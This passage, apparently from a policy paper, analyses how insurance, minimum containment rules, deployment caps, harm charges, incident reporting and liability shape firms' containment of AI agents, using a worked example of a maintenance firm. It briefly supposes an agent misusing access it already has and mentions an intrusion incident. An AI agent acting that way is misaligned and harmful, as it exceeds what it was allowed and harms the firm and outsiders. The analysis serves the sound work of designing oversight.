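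Controls that work against ordinary attacks may also do little to reduce the risk from agents. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in that figure, but the worry is reasonable, because a stronger password policy wouldn't stop an agent from misusing access it already has. A discount for such controls would lower the firm's premium without reducing the insurer's risk from agents.

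### Proposals to expand AI insurance

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, September 2026) proposes four policy interventions to build a robust US market for AI insurance. Allen, who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), wants insurance to speed up AI adoption.

Government help that speeds adoption can weaken containment, depending on its form. If the government paid half of every premium, the maintenance firm's total cost would be $470,000 at B and $640,000 at C, so the firm would go back to B. With a grant that didn't vary with the premium, C would still be cheaper. Free government cover for very large losses also weakens the firm's incentive to contain the agent, because the firm no longer pays for that part of the risk.

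*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report that Rosanes describes, argues that cover with limits in the billions could be available by 2030 if the industry coordinates on data, standards, monitoring and pricing. For catastrophes, it suggests catastrophe bonds, government support or a mutual company through which developers might insure one another. The mutual's members would have a reason to inspect each other because each would help pay for the others' losses.

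Other proposals would have the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, who would then have an incentive to please them. Weil would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money.

That argument is strong only for losses within the policy's limit. The example in the discussion of punitive damages was a $10 billion disaster with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but an insurer with a $50 million limit expects to pay only $5,000 of it. That insurer would have almost as little reason as a hired auditor to look for the causes of a disaster, unless the same faults also caused ordinary incidents.

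### A required minimum of containment

Instead of relying on premiums, a regulator can require a level of containment. To set that level well, the regulator must know what each tier costs, how much risk it removes and how much harm an incident would cause, and these differ between firms. The next table applies two possible rules to three firms with the same tier costs and incident probabilities but different losses.

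| Own loss | Outside loss | Tier the firm chooses | Best tier for everyone | Yearly saving to everyone if B is the minimum | Yearly saving to everyone if C is the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $3 million | A | B | $330,000 | $160,000 |
| $2 million | $1 million | B | B | $0 | −$240,000 |
| $2 million | $6 million | B | C | $0 | $110,000 |

With one firm of each kind, requiring at least B saves $330,000 a year and requiring C saves only $30,000. A regulator also needs to know less to set the lower standard, because B is better than A whenever the total cost of an incident to everyone would exceed $1.25 million. A regulator who could tell the three firms apart and set a different minimum for each would save $440,000.

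Firms may comply on paper but not in practice. If the maintenance firm's staff bypass tier C for even a tenth of the work, everyone would probably be better off with tier B. Requiring a specific technology can also discourage firms from adopting a better one. The rule could instead require a result, such as blocking data from leaving except to approved addresses. That leaves room for better methods, but inspectors need more skill to check compliance.

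### A cap on deployment

Inspectors may find it easier to count agents, or to see which jobs they do, than to assess containment. A regulator can use that information to cap deployment, but still needs to know what the forbidden work is worth. As in Choi's model, the firm also continues to defend the remaining deployments only as much as serves its own interests.

A cap on deployment may even lead a firm to use less containment. Suppose a cap halves the maintenance agent's work and halves the chance of an incident at every tier, while the cost of containment stays the same because most of it is engineering. The firm would then pay $200,000 a year at A and $230,000 at B, so it would drop its containment and move to A. The chance of an incident would rise from 0.08 to 0.10, even though the agent did half as much work. If the cost of containment also halved, the firm would stay at B and the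 chance would fall to 0.04.

Firms can also get round a cap on the number of agents by giving each agent more access. A limit on what agents may do, such as a ban on deleting customers' backups without separate authorisation, avoids this problem and is close to a containment rule.

### A charge on expected harm

A regulator could instead charge the firm for the harm it is likely to do to others. With an outside loss of $6 million, the yearly charge would be $1.2 million at A, $480,000 at B and $60,000 at C. Adding these charges to the firm's own costs gives the same totals as strict liability, so the firm picks C. The firm pays the charge whether or not an incident happens, so it can't avoid paying by having too few assets to cover the harm when one does.

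The regulator has to estimate both the incident probability and the outside loss for each deployment. These estimates can be somewhat wrong without changing which tier a firm chooses. The maintenance firm picks tier C as long as the regulator estimates the outside loss at more than about $4.43 million. But a charge that is too high can make the firm give up a useful agent.

The charge must also depend on containment. A flat fee of $300,000 per agent would leave the maintenance firm at B, since it adds the same amount to every tier. But a charge that depends on containment gives firms a reason to overstate it, just as they would to an insurer. An insurer that believes them loses money when the claims arrive, while a regulator that believes them may never notice the mistake. Victims receive nothing from a charge unless the government sets up a fund for them. A firm that faces both a full charge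 and full liability pays for the same harm twice.

### Reporting incidents and controls

Disclosure rules require the least knowledge from the regulator, which has to define what firms must report and check that they report it. Incident reports would help insurers estimate probabilities and help victims learn that they have a claim. At an event on agent containment failures held with CSIS, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from AI companies are not enough and called for mandatory reporting.

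Firms have good reason to hide incidents when they can. Suppose news of an incident would cost the maintenance firm $3 million in business, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out. Hiding it costs the firm $600,000 on average, plus 20% of any fine, so the fine would have to exceed $12 million to make public reporting cheaper, and the firm probably couldn't pay that. If the regulator kept reports confidential, and reporting took $100,000 of staff time, any fine above $500,000 would be enough.

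A regulator can compile statistics from confidential reports, but customers can't use those reports to choose a safer firm. The regulator could combine confidential and public reporting by publishing totals for each type of containment without naming firms, and requiring public notice only when outsiders need to protect themselves.

Reports on a firm's controls would help customers directly if customers understood them, but the reports could also help attackers find weaknesses. A certificate that the firm has passed an inspection reveals less than a list of approved addresses, but customers then have to trust the inspector.

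### When clients can't see security

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model last updated in 2024, examines what a regulator can do when clients can't see how much firms invest in security. Firms invest to protect themselves and their clients from attacks. They may try to signal this investment to attract clients, but they still invest too little. A regulator can require a minimum investment or use consumer protection law to shift the cost of attacks from clients to firms. In the model, either policy leads firms to invest the constrained-efficient amount, the best possible given the limits on information.

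The two policies can give different results for the maintenance firm. If it has only $4 million to lose, shifting the losses won't move it from B to C, but a requirement to use C will. But a regulator who believed that C cost $750,000 a year instead of $600,000 would set B as the minimum. Shifting the losses would still lead the firm to choose C if it could pay for them, because it knows the real cost of C.

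The policies also differ in how they protect people who aren't customers. Suppose $4 million of the outside loss falls on the firm's customers and $2 million on strangers. A law that protects only customers would make the firm take a loss of $6 million into account, just below the $6.43 million at which it would choose C. A required minimum protects both groups.

### Regulation or liability?

Shavell proposed four considerations for choosing between regulation before an accident and liability after it. For AI agents, they don't all favor the same choice.

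The first is who knows more about the risk. The maintenance firm knows which permissions its agent needs, and a regulator would struggle to keep up with them. A regulator who collects incident reports may know more about faults that recur across firms, such as test environments with an unintended internet connection. This division of knowledge favours rules for common precautions and liability for the details of a particular job.

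Regulation works better than liability when firms can't pay for the harm they cause. Liability gives these firms too little reason to take care, which is known as the judgment-proof problem, but inspectors can still enforce a requirement on them. Compulsory insurance is an alternative if insurers can observe how well a firm contains its agents. Regulation also works better than liability when victims are unlikely to sue.

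Liability can cost less to run than inspections, because courts get involved only after an incident. Suppose an inspection costs $20,000 per deployment each year and a lawsuit costs $500,000. Lawsuits would average $5,000 a year for a deployment at C and $40,000 at B, so inspections are cheaper only when the yearly chance of an incident is above 4%. Inspecting every low-risk agent would probably waste money.

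These considerations support combining a minimum standard with strict liability. A requirement of at least B would stop the worst choices by firms that can't pay damages or won't face a lawsuit. Strict liability would then lead firms with more assets to choose C where the harm justifies it, without the regulator having to identify them. In Shavell's 1983 model, too, using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone.

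### What the law requires so far

Much of what governments have published on containing agents is still advice, such as the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance and Singapore's framework. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Once these duties apply, developers must design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Deployers must assign competent people to do this and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

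An agent that patches ordinary business software would usually fall outside the high-risk class. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity but doesn't specify whether that means a container, an allow-list or a separate machine. Standards bodies and firms have to decide that.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The Act defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the intrusion at Hugging Face might not have counted as one.
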